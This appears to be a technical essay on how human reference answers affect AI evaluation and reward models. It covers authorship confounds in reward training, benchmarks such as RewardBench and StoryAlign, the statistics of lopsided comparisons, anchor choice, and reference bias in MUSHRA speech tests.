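**Reference quality.** The quality of the human references affects how well a model appears to do, as seen most clearly in studies that tested one model against two sets of references. WebGPT's answers were preferred to forum answers 69 percent of the time and to demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time. Instruct Davinci clearly beat the dataset summaries but tied with freelancers. The date when models are said to have passed people at news summaries could therefore be off by years, depending on whether the models were compared with a website's bullet points or a paid writer's summaries.

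GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both used experienced professionals, so better references can't explain the gap between their results. The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, audio, video and 3D work in the Remote Labor Index because earlier tests had focused on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. Models' early successes on the index included reports and data retrieval, as well as sound effects and logos.

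**Task length.** On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A model has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result on a longer task. If it has a 95 percent chance of completing each hour's worth of work acceptably, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it has a 90 percent chance of completing a 2-hour task acceptably and a 23 percent chance for a 29-hour task.

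The Remote Labor Index doesn't fit this pattern. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancers and found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on longer projects. Models can produce digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear. Across such varied work, the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Length probably predicts difficulty better within one kind of work than between kinds.

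How much the instructions leave open may also matter. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. Someone who does the job every day would often know these details already. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks on both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean a model could take over a profession.

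Epoch AI later tried models on its own staff's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research projects, where models have to gather much of the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The score measures work against a list of requirements, so it isn't a win rate against Epoch's staff.

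A 50-word summary is easy to check. A model can reread it before submitting it, and a labeler can compare it with the original post in a few minutes. Developers can therefore collect thousands of these judgments and train on them, as OpenAI did in 2020. GDPval's comparisons take more than an hour each, which makes them too expensive to collect on that scale.

Models can also produce better work when they check it themselves. With OpenAI's new prompt on GDPval, GPT-5 inspected its finished files 97 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, and Patwardhan and colleagues partly credit this for a drop in formatting errors. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had a second copy of the system review each deliverable as a demanding client would and send it back for changes, and found that this helped. The reviewer can only catch problems it can see. To notice that a ring's prongs are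 wrong, for example, it has to open the 3D file in the right program, rotate the ring and know what a jeweler would expect.

Judges who can't check the work properly may overrate models, just as judges who saw only single sentences missed faults in machine translations. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. The same judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' rate for that model.

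## What human references teach a reward model

A reward model is also an automated judge, and comparisons that include human references may teach it to recognize who wrote an answer instead of how good the answer is. References can also help without teaching the reward model anything, by serving as the zero point for its scores.

### Setting the zero

After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues later did the same with demonstrations. If the references average 2.3, the developer subtracts 2.3 from every score, so a summary that scored 3.3 now scores 1.

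A summary that scores +1 has log-odds of 1 against an answer that scores zero, which is a 73 percent chance of winning. Its chance against a randomly chosen reference is lower, because references vary and the good ones lower its chance more than the bad ones raise it. If the references' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the summary should beat a random one about 70 percent of the time, or about 65 percent if the standard deviation is 2.

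Since every answer loses the same 2.3 points, the shift changes neither the ranking of answers nor what the policy learns. Where zero falls would matter only if some answers were given a zero instead of being scored. An unfinished summary given a zero would be far below average on the old scale but as good as a typical reference on the new one.

This zero is an average over all prompts, so a summary can score +1 and still be worse than the reference for the same post. Developers who want +1 to mean the same thing for every prompt can instead subtract the score of that prompt's reference.

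### How authorship becomes a score

References can do harm when they are part of the training data. The worst case is a reward model that can detect who wrote an answer and sees nothing else. It gives every human answer a bonus of b and every model sample a zero. If references win a share p of their comparisons with model samples, the average loss is

loss = −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b)).

The slope of this loss is σ(b) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(b) = p, which means

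b = log(p / (1 − p)).

The best-fitting bonus b for human authorship is the log-odds that references win. It is +1.39 if they win 80 percent of the time and −1.73, a penalty for sounding human, if they win 15 percent. Comparisons between two model samples don't affect b, since neither side receives it.

A reward model can lower its loss substantially by detecting which answer is the human reference. A model that gives each answer a 50 percent chance of winning has a loss of 0.69 per comparison. When references win 80 percent of the time, predicting from authorship alone cuts the loss to 0.50 and gets 80 percent of the labels right. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another less often than that, so high accuracy on such comparisons doesn't show that a reward model has learned to judge quality.

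Real reward models also take the text as input. If they could measure quality perfectly, and quality were the only reason references won, the best bonus would be zero. But quality is harder to detect than typos or stock phrases, so some bonus is likely to remain.

Adding new labels to old ones can make the bonus wrong for both. If references beat a weak model in 80 percent of 1,000 old comparisons and a strong model in only 15 percent of 1,000 new ones, they win 47.5 percent overall, and the best-fitting bonus is −0.10. Fitting the old labels alone would give +1.39, and fitting the new ones alone would give −1.73.

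When old comparisons outnumber new ones four to one, references win 67 percent overall. The reward model then learns a bonus of +0.71 for human authorship, even though labelers prefer the current model's answers 85 percent of the time. This is a risk for any project that keeps all its labels, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

The two effects cancel out only if the reward model can't distinguish the old model's samples from the new model's. If it can, it may score old samples 0, references 1.39 and new samples 3.12, which fits both sets of labels. Its predictions are then right on average, but it still scores answers by their source, and it now rewards whatever is typical of the newest model.

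### What a policy would imitate

A policy trained on a positive bonus gets more reward for looking human. For Reddit summaries, that could mean adding misspellings and question marks without summarizing the post any better. A negative bonus pushes the policy away from anything people do more often than models. Since the policy already writes like a model, it would exaggerate the traits of its own writing.

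Even a small reward bonus can have a large effect. In theory, if a feature earns a bonus of b, training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model multiplies the feature's odds by e^(b/β), other things being equal. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final policies. At that setting, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which would raise a feature from 10 percent of answers to 45 percent. A bonus of −0.1 would reduce it to 1.5 percent. Actual training usually stops short of this optimum, but the −0.10 from the pooled labels is not negligible.

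A test by Stiennon and colleagues shows that a reward model can learn to prefer summaries that ask for advice, even when the question is irrelevant. They took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question 66 percent of the time, and the larger one about 26 percent. Such a question often belongs in summaries of relationship posts, which were common in the training data. But model-written summaries of those posts ask for advice too, so the test doesn't show that the reward model was favoring human authorship.

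The confound doesn't seem to have hurt that project much, since the trained policies beat the references. One likely reason is that the references and the baseline samples were fairly evenly matched. Labelers preferred the references to a late supervised baseline 57 percent of the time, a bonus of only 0.28. The earlier baselines in most of the training pairs were probably weaker, so the bonus there may have been larger. The baselines were also trained to imitate Reddit summaries, which made their samples harder to tell apart from the references. A modern chatbot's answers are usually much easier to distinguish from a person's.

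### A reward model for stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, first trained a reward model with human-written stories as the preferred answers and stories by language models as the rejected ones. Training converged quickly, but on a test of choosing the best of four stories, the reward model was right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Xia and colleagues suspect that the reward model relied on superficial differences in language and ignored the quality of the stories. This is plausible, but the model can't have learned to recognize human writing in general. In 509 of the test's 1,133 sets, the correct answer is the only human story. A perfect detector of human writing would get all of those right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, scoring about 59 percent. The reward model probably learned something narrower that didn't help on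 the test, such as the formatting of one website or the habits of particular models.

Existing reward models tended to make the opposite mistake. They did worse when the correct answer was a human story than when language models wrote all four stories. Xia and colleagues also tried an established method in which a language model scores each story. This method picked the correct answer in 94 percent of the all-machine sets but only 54 percent of the sets with a human story.

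Part of this 40-point gap may come from how the test was built. For the all-machine sets, four language models scored the stories first, and people then checked most of the rankings instead of making their own. Another language model could easily agree with those scores. For the other sets, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped the 91 of 600 cases that annotators marked as "unsure". People asked to confirm an answer may be too ready to do so, and a blind comparison might have favored a machine's story in some of the remaining cases.

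### Human solutions and machine errors

A test can measure the wrong skill even when its labels are correct, as they should more often be in mathematics, where problems have right answers. For its mathematics problems, *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, always paired a correct reference solution written by a person with an incorrect solution written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model could therefore get every pair right by recognizing human writing, without doing any mathematics.

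Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, pointed out that the human solutions were also shorter and had fewer steps. They built an alternative, RewardMATH, with 483 problems. For each problem, GPT-4 rewrote the correct human solution in the more detailed style of machine-written solutions, and the reward model has to rank this rewritten version above nine incorrect solutions by various models. *AceMath* (2024), which introduces a family of mathematics models, reports results on both tests.

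| Reward model | RewardBench: human solution against one error | RewardMATH: rewritten solution against nine errors |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

The larger number of incorrect solutions explains some of the drop, but not most of it. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model that ranks the correct solution above a single incorrect one 98.7 percent of the time should rank it above all nine about 92 percent of the time. ArmoRM did so only 20.5 percent of the time, which under the same assumption corresponds to about 64 percent against a single incorrect solution. The incorrect solutions also contain different errors, so the figures don't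 show how much of the drop comes from the change in writing style.

The Skywork model did worse than the others on RewardBench but better than several of them on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that it struggled with human solutions because they leave out steps. The model scores each step, so a terse solution gives it fewer steps to score. The difference in style that helped other reward models pick the right answer may have kept this one from doing so.

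Later tests removed the human solutions or made the comparison more even. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), uses one correct and three incorrect model answers for each mathematics problem, and the team checked every problem by hand. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark as a whole, though it also has harder prompts and more answers to choose from. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) kept the RewardMATH problems but used only one randomly chosen incorrect answer for each, so guessing is again right 50 percent of the time. Judges with outside tools outperformed ordinary LLM judges by more on these pairs than on the RewardBench pairs.

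These results show that accuracy on pairs of this kind is weak evidence of mathematical ability. They do not prove that the reward models learned to favor human solutions from references in their own training data. A preference for short solutions would be enough to pass the first test, and the reward models could have learned that preference from model samples.

### LLM judges and human summaries

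Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found that LLM judges preferred machine writing. They had nine fairly small language models compare human summaries with generated ones in more than 94,000 judgments. To limit the effect of length, they used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the generators for about 100 words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

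The judges rarely chose the human summary. They even preferred summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. Most judges preferred generated text most strongly when the two summaries shared few words and phrases. As the wording became more similar, the judges increasingly chose by position, picking whichever summary came first or last.

Fang and colleagues didn't have people judge the same pairs, so it isn't clear how much of this preference is a mistake. Some of the human summaries were CNN/Daily Mail highlights, which are often poor, so a good judge should sometimes prefer the generated summary. The result is more worrying for the smallest model's summaries, which were probably not much better than the human ones, if at all.

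### Biases with other causes

Reward models can also learn to score machine-style writing highly from data without references. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five features of model answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, then compared reward models' choices with people's. On average across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

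Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. By the same formula as for authorship, a reward model based only on this feature would give lists a bonus of 0.64. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent, which gives a bonus of only 0.18, yet the reward models' preference for jargon was much stronger than people's. The same calculation gives a bonus to any visible feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, regardless of who wrote them.

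Reward models may also do badly on human stories because they are bad at judging creative writing in general. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, all written by language models. It excluded texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Of three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, the best reached 81.8 percent on the English texts, but another got only 50.3 percent on the Chinese ones. Some of the failures on Xia and colleagues' test may therefore have nothing to do with human authorship.

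A developer could isolate the effect of references by training two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one with reference pairs and one without. Both would score human and model answers that labelers had found equally good. If the first reward model gave either the human or the model answers a larger advantage than the second did, the reference pairs would be the likely cause. Xia and colleagues came closest to this test when they replaced their human–machine contrasts with other training pairs, but they changed several things at once.

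### Training without asking a labeler

In all of these cases, somebody checked which answer was better. Some training methods skip this step and always count the human answer as the winner. This saves a lot of labeling and works well as long as people write better answers than the model.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a version of this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine video games using people's choices between short clips of play and recorded demonstrations by a human player. In one setup, they also generated comparisons automatically by labeling clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's initial play. The agent was usually weak at that stage, so few of these labels were likely to be wrong. But agents trained on demonstrations and preferences eventually outplayed people in two of the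 games. If the automatic labeling had continued, many of the later labels would have been wrong.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption in every round of training. The method, called SPIN, needs no separate reward model. In each round, a frozen copy of the current model, π_old, writes an answer y′ to a prompt that already has a human answer y. The new model π then trains on

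loss = −log σ(λ[log(π(y)/π_old(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_old(y′))]),

where λ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls when the new model makes the human answer more likely, and its predecessor's answer less likely, than the predecessor did. The new model then becomes the frozen copy for the next round.

At the start of a round, π and π_old are identical, and the loss pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary imitation of human answers. The push away from the model's own answers initially cancels out on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. It has an effect only once π begins to differ from π_old. Training stops changing the model when it produces each answer exactly as often as people do, because no change can then make human answers more likely without making the model's own answers more likely too.

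Chen and colleagues report that SPIN raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The answers treated as human in that experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT, so the model was learning to match a stronger model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits what the method can achieve.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a more recent method in which a policy and a critic train against each other. The critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer, and earns a reward for picking out the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Cai and Provilkov tested RARO on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, and it did better than other methods that have no way to check answers automatically. Because the critic keeps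 training, it can stop relying on clues that the policy has learned to imitate. But it earns a reward for picking the expert's answer even when the policy's answer is better.

In the earlier example, 20 percent of references and 5 percent of the new policy's summaries contain an invented fact. Only the reference contains an invented fact in 19 percent of pairs (0.20 × 0.95), and only the policy's summary does in 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80). If the human answer always counts as the winner, the summary with the invented fact wins 19 of every 23 pairs in which the two sides differ. A reward model whose only input was this feature would give invented facts a bonus of log(19/4), or 1.56.

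The training signal would therefore push the policy to invent more facts until it did so as often as people do. Labelers who checked the facts would have pushed it to invent fewer. More data doesn't help, because the rule for choosing the winner causes the problem. This can happen even while the policy usually loses to people, because it can already be better than they are at spelling or arithmetic, and the rule would train it to be worse at those.

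Assuming that the human answer is better is safest where someone has verified it and the model often fails, as with proofs or hard number puzzles. For open-ended writing, developers can have labelers judge a random sample of the pairs blind, but a small sample can't rule out a high error rate. Xia and colleagues checked 20 pairs when they assumed that human stories were better than a model's rewrites of them. Even if the human story was better in all 20, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent.

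### Reducing the confound

One remedy is to have people edit answers instead of writing them. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible, then tested whether their reward models preferred the edited versions. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so the models can't rely much on signs of authorship. The larger reward model chose the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, close to the 84.1 percent rate for a separate group of people.

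When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people. Ordinary comparisons might not reveal this weakness. Stiennon and colleagues used the edits only as a test, so their results don't show how much training on such pairs would help.

Xia and colleagues used human stories in training without making the human text the preferred answer. They gave two language models the same opening and instructions, but gave only one the human author's continuation. That model's version became the preferred answer. Because models wrote both versions, the main difference between them was the human author's ideas.

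They combined about 10,000 of these pairs with three other sources. About 6,000 pairs compared two human stories and preferred the more widely read one. Another 30,000 preferred a human story to a rewrite that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by spoiling the ending. The rest, a little over half of the total, compared two machine stories. The better of their two reward models, StoryReward-Qwen, chose correctly in 75.0 percent of the test sets, compared with 53.5 percent for its starting model, Qwen3-8B.

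To measure what each source contributed, they replaced it with an equal number of pairs in which a larger model's story beat a smaller one's.

| Pairs replaced | Number of pairs | Accuracy without them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human stories | about 6,000 | 73.9% | 1.1 points |
| Guided and unguided continuations | about 10,000 | 72.8% | 2.2 points |
| Human story and worsened rewrite | about 30,000 | 69.9% | 5.1 points |

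The rewrites helped most, even though a person wrote the winner in every pair. Keeping most of the original story in the loser probably helped, because it left fewer irrelevant differences between the two versions. The guided continuations did slightly better per pair, but the test is too small to be sure. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a loss of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

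Some of the confound may remain. StoryReward-Qwen tended to choose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the best stories had. People vary their sentence lengths more than models do, and Xia and colleagues think the reward model may treat this variation as a sign of quality.

Matching the two answers' length and style removes the most obvious clues. *RM-Bench* (2024), another test of reward models, does this closely for mathematics, where correct answers average 319 tokens and incorrect ones 321. It also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions of both, to test whether a reward model still scores the correct answer higher when the incorrect one looks more polished. For references, a developer could have one language model rewrite both the human and the machine answer in the same style. Rewriting may introduce errors, so people should judge the rewritten versions,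 not the originals.

Where matching isn't possible, developers can add training pairs that work against the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a certain feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained reward models on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the new pairs trained the models to penalize these features more than people do. A developer who added typos to rejected answers to cancel a bonus for human writing could overcorrect in the same way.

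Another approach trains the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that this roughly halved the accuracy a reward model lost when they altered the wording of difficult chat examples. Policies trained with the more robust reward model won up to 59 percent of comparisons with policies trained with an ordinary one. Applying this method to human references and a language model's paraphrases of them should also weaken the link between human phrasing and reward, though they did not test this.

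Developers can easily check for the confound by reporting accuracy separately for each combination of sources. The scoring method that Xia and colleagues tried was right in 94 percent of all-machine sets but 54 percent of sets with a human story. Its average, weighted by the number of sets, is about 76 percent, slightly above StoryReward-Qwen's 75.0 percent. Anyone who saw only the overall figures would think the two methods were equally good and miss the 40-point gap.

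For pairs of one human and one model answer, splitting the results by which answer won also helps show whether a reward model judges quality or only detects authorship. If references win 80 percent of the time, a reward model that always picks the human answer is right in 80 percent of all pairs, including every pair that the human answer won and none that the model answer won. A reward model that judges quality should do reasonably well on both groups.

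## What a reference that keeps losing can still measure

When a model beats the human references 95 times out of 100, the developer learns little from another comparison, so measuring new models this way takes more and more comparisons as the models improve. The check for labeler drift still works, because neither side of its fixed pair is a new model.

### How much a lopsided comparison reveals

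Suppose a developer raises a model's log-odds of beating the reference answers by 0.1. Its win rate rises by about 2.5 points if it was evenly matched with the references, but by only about half a point if it was already winning 95 percent of the time. Chance error is also smaller at the higher win rate, but it shrinks by a smaller factor, from 2.5 points to 1.1 in a study of 400 comparisons.

Statisticians combine these two effects in a measure called Fisher information. For one comparison that the model wins with probability p, the information about the log-odds is p(1 − p). After n independent comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is about

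1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

| Win rate | Log-odds | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.1275 | 196 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

When a model beats the reference 85 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.5's share of wins and ties on GDPval, measuring the gap takes only twice as many comparisons as in an even contest. That is still expensive when each comparison takes an expert more than an hour. At 99 percent, it takes 25 times as many. The formula is symmetrical, so a reference that wins 95 percent of the time is just as uninformative as one that loses that often.

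*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with four players whose Bradley–Terry scores are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The two strongest have never played each other. The third player loses to the strongest 88 percent of the time and to the runner-up 73 percent of the time, so with enough of those games we can tell which of the two is better. The weakest player loses every game against both, so its results don't help us compare them.

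Lopsided games still have some use. The ranking method in the same paper uses them to sort players into rough leagues, then estimates each player's skill from games against close opponents.

### Two models that almost always win

Suppose a model wins 94 percent of its comparisons with the references and its successor wins 96 percent. The log-odds of these win rates are 2.75 and 3.18, a difference of 0.43. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the successor should win about 60 percent of direct comparisons with the older model, an improvement that would please most developers.

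Comparisons against the references barely show the successor's lead over the earlier model. With 400 comparisons each, the earlier model would be expected to win 376 (94 percent) and the successor 384 (96 percent). The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the 95 percent range for the successor's lead runs from −1 to 5 points. To detect the lead with 80 percent probability, the developer would need about 1,860 comparisons per model, or 3,700 in total, whereas comparing the two models directly would take about 180.

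Careless labels make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose labelers choose at random in 6 percent of comparisons. A perfect model would then win only 97 percent, since it would lose half of the random choices. The successor's 96 percent would be close to that maximum, and the same two win rates would imply that it wins about 74 percent of direct comparisons instead of 60. The developer would have to know the rate of careless choices very accurately to tell whether the figure is 60 or 74.

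A high win rate can also hide a small group of prompts on which the references are still competitive. If a model always wins on 90 percent of prompts and is evenly matched on the other 10 percent, its overall win rate is 95 percent, but only the evenly matched prompts provide any information. One comparison on those prompts is therefore as informative as ten spread over the whole set. Developers could look for such prompts in older models' results, but they should measure the new model with fresh judgments, because some of the older models' losses happened by chance.

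References that nearly always lose can still reveal a serious failure. If a mistake in training lowers a model's win rate from 96 to 85 percent, about 110 comparisons for each version would be enough to detect the drop with 80 percent probability. A developer could keep a small number of reference comparisons to catch such failures, even after it stops using them to rank good models.

### Strong, weak and middling anchors

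Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a mid-strength anchor ranks models better than a very strong one. They took their 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark with 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 creative writing requests. Five LLM judges each compared every pair of the 22 models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 judgments. This gave a full ranking for each judge, and the researchers checked the ranking from each single anchor against it.

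Agreement between the two rankings formed an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's strength, because weak anchors did badly as well as strong ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, as the anchor gave a rank correlation of 0.827, barely higher than the 0.818 for o3, the strongest.

The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. All five judges' rankings were least accurate with o3 as the anchor. But with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick was a fairly good anchor, with a correlation of 0.922, compared with 0.662 for o3.

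The explanation is the same as for the four players. When two rivals were each judged against o3, they got different verdicts only 45 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

Suppose the better of two models has the better verdict in 55 percent of the cases where their verdicts differ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting its advantage, we would need 1,372 prompts with o3 and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark has. If the better model had the better verdict in 60 percent of those cases, we would need 341 and 251.

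Adding prompts improved the typical anchor's ranking but did little to improve the ranking based on o3. With about 600 prompts, the average anchor's ranking agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena about as well as the full ranking did. The o3 ranking agreed with the votes much less, even with all 750 prompts.

The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. The correlation between the full rankings and the human votes ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a difference of 0.18. Replacing the worst anchor with the best one raised the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

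Recording how strongly a judge prefers an answer recovers some of the lost information. The judges in this study chose among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. With an average anchor, a test that used only the direction of the difference between two models' verdicts needed 1,143 prompts to detect the smaller advantage, while a test that also used the size of the difference needed 930. Human labelers can also record how strong their preferences are, as they did on the 9-point scale in OpenAI's summarization project.

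All of these anchors were models, so applying the results to human references is an inference. A set of human references may come from many writers, and a few of their answers could stay competitive long after the average one has fallen behind.

Human references can also become much less informative than o3 was. In the example with win rates of 94 and 96 percent, the two models would get different verdicts on only 9.5 percent of prompts if their losses were independent. The figure for o3 was 45 percent, partly because its five-level verdicts counted a slight win and a clear win as different.

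Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" means mediocre among the models being ranked. When those models improve, the best anchor is a stronger one, but a set of human references that was well matched in 2020 stays the same.

### Why the drift check still works

In the summarization project, labelers preferred a late supervised baseline to the references 43 percent of the time. Each such comparison carries 0.245 units of information, 98 percent of the maximum. If a developer saved those references and baseline samples, they would be as closely matched today, however good the newest models are. If labelers' preference rate then moved away from 43 percent, that would be a sign that their standards, or the mix of labelers, had changed.

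In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) played samples from years of past contests to new listeners. For each contest, the new ratings of the systems correlated strongly with the original ones. This suggests that old material can still produce consistent judgments, though a correlation would not reveal a change that affected every system equally, such as all the new listeners being half a point stricter.

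The main weakness of an old fixed pair is that it may no longer resemble what labelers judge. The Reddit summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and many of the differences between them came from plain mistakes, such as misreading the story. Labelers today may spend most of their time comparing two long, accurate answers that differ in tone or emphasis. If they become less patient with long explanations, comparing two one-sentence summaries won't reveal the change, and a stable rate on the old pair will be accurate but nearly irrelevant to the new labels.

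Labelers may also notice that the old pairs look different from the rest of the queue. If they suspect that an item is a test, they may judge it more carefully than usual, and the check would then measure how they behave when they think the developer is watching.

The other items in a test can also change ratings. In a later study by the same two speech researchers, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), listeners rated some systems lower when the test included only high-quality systems. One system that had done well in the full test came last among the synthetic voices in two of the narrower ones. A choice between two answers is probably less sensitive to this effect than a rating, since better items around them make both answers look worse. But the conditions still differ somewhat when a fixed pair appears among 2020-quality answers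 in one batch and 2026-quality answers in another.

### When the human recording is the ceiling

Speech researchers have also had to deal with human references that lose. *TTSDS2* (2025) examined 20 open text-to-speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. Developers had reported that three of these systems matched human recordings in listening tests and that four others did better. MUSHRA, a common listening test, is built on the assumption that no system can sound better than the human recording.

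ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the rules for MUSHRA. Listeners hear an original recording, labeled as the reference, and score several versions of it from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabeled copy of the original and some that researchers deliberately degraded. Listeners must give at least one version 100, because the original is among them. Researchers exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15 percent of the items.

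These rules make sense for audio compression, which can at best preserve the original recording. But a text-to-speech system works from written text, and it may read that text better than the person in the recording did.

For *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil, and later ran a smaller test in English. In the standard test in Tamil, the best system, StyleTTS2, scored 71 and the human recordings scored 85. But 15 listeners who compared the two directly, without knowing which was which, preferred StyleTTS2 in 54 percent of cases and the recording in 41 percent. In English, the system scored 73 and the recordings 83, yet listeners preferred the system slightly more often, 44 percent to 39.

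Varadhan and colleagues call this reference-matching bias. Listeners who have just heard the "correct" version tend to lower a system's score for any difference from it, even a better rhythm or a livelier tone. In a survey after the test, 89 listeners compared two systems with a recording, and 55 percent chose the same system and gave its closeness to the recording as their reason.

The rule for excluding listeners makes the bias worse, because it removes people who think the recording is mediocre. When the researchers applied stricter versions of the rule, the systems' scores fell and the recordings' scores rose, although the ranking stayed the same. A preference project would make a similar mistake if it tested labelers' attention with pairs in which the human reference was supposed to win. Once models write better answers than the references, such a test would exclude labelers who correctly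 prefer the models' answers.

Varadhan and colleagues propose to stop playing the labeled recording, while keeping the hidden copy among the items listeners score. They also propose to replace the overall impression with a scoresheet. Listeners rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm, and a formula averages these ratings and subtracts points for errors, such as 5 for a slight mispronunciation and 25 for a skipped word. The table shows the human recordings' lead over the best system, in points, for each version of the test.

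| Language | Standard test | Without the labeled recording | Without it and with the scoresheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Tamil | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| English | 9.4 | not tested | 1.1 |

Removing the label clearly reduced the penalty. The effect of the scoresheet is harder to judge because it also narrowed the range of scores. In Tamil, a deliberately bad version rose from 20 points in the standard test to 55 in the combined one, so a smaller lead for the recordings doesn't necessarily mean a fairer comparison. Listeners also took nearly twice as long with the scoresheet. The recordings stayed ahead in every version of the test, even in Tamil and English, where listeners in the direct comparisons preferred the system, so although the changes reduced the bias, they may not have removed it.

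ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) gives listeners no reference. In a guide to its listening tests, ITU recommends this method where faithfulness to a reference is the wrong thing to rate.

Beating a human recording in a direct comparison is limited evidence that synthetic speech sounds human. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often listeners mistook synthetic speech for a human voice. Systems that had apparently matched people in direct comparisons often failed this test. One reason is that some of the human recordings were monotonous and so easy to match, much as the news highlights were easy for summarization models to beat.

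Even in a test that avoids these biases, researchers have to choose between a stable anchor and a sensitive one. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) proposes a version of MUSHRA in which listeners rate one system at a time alongside the same recording and the same degraded anchor. Researchers can then rescale the results so that the recording and the anchor each keep a fixed score, which corrects for changes in listeners' expectations over the years.

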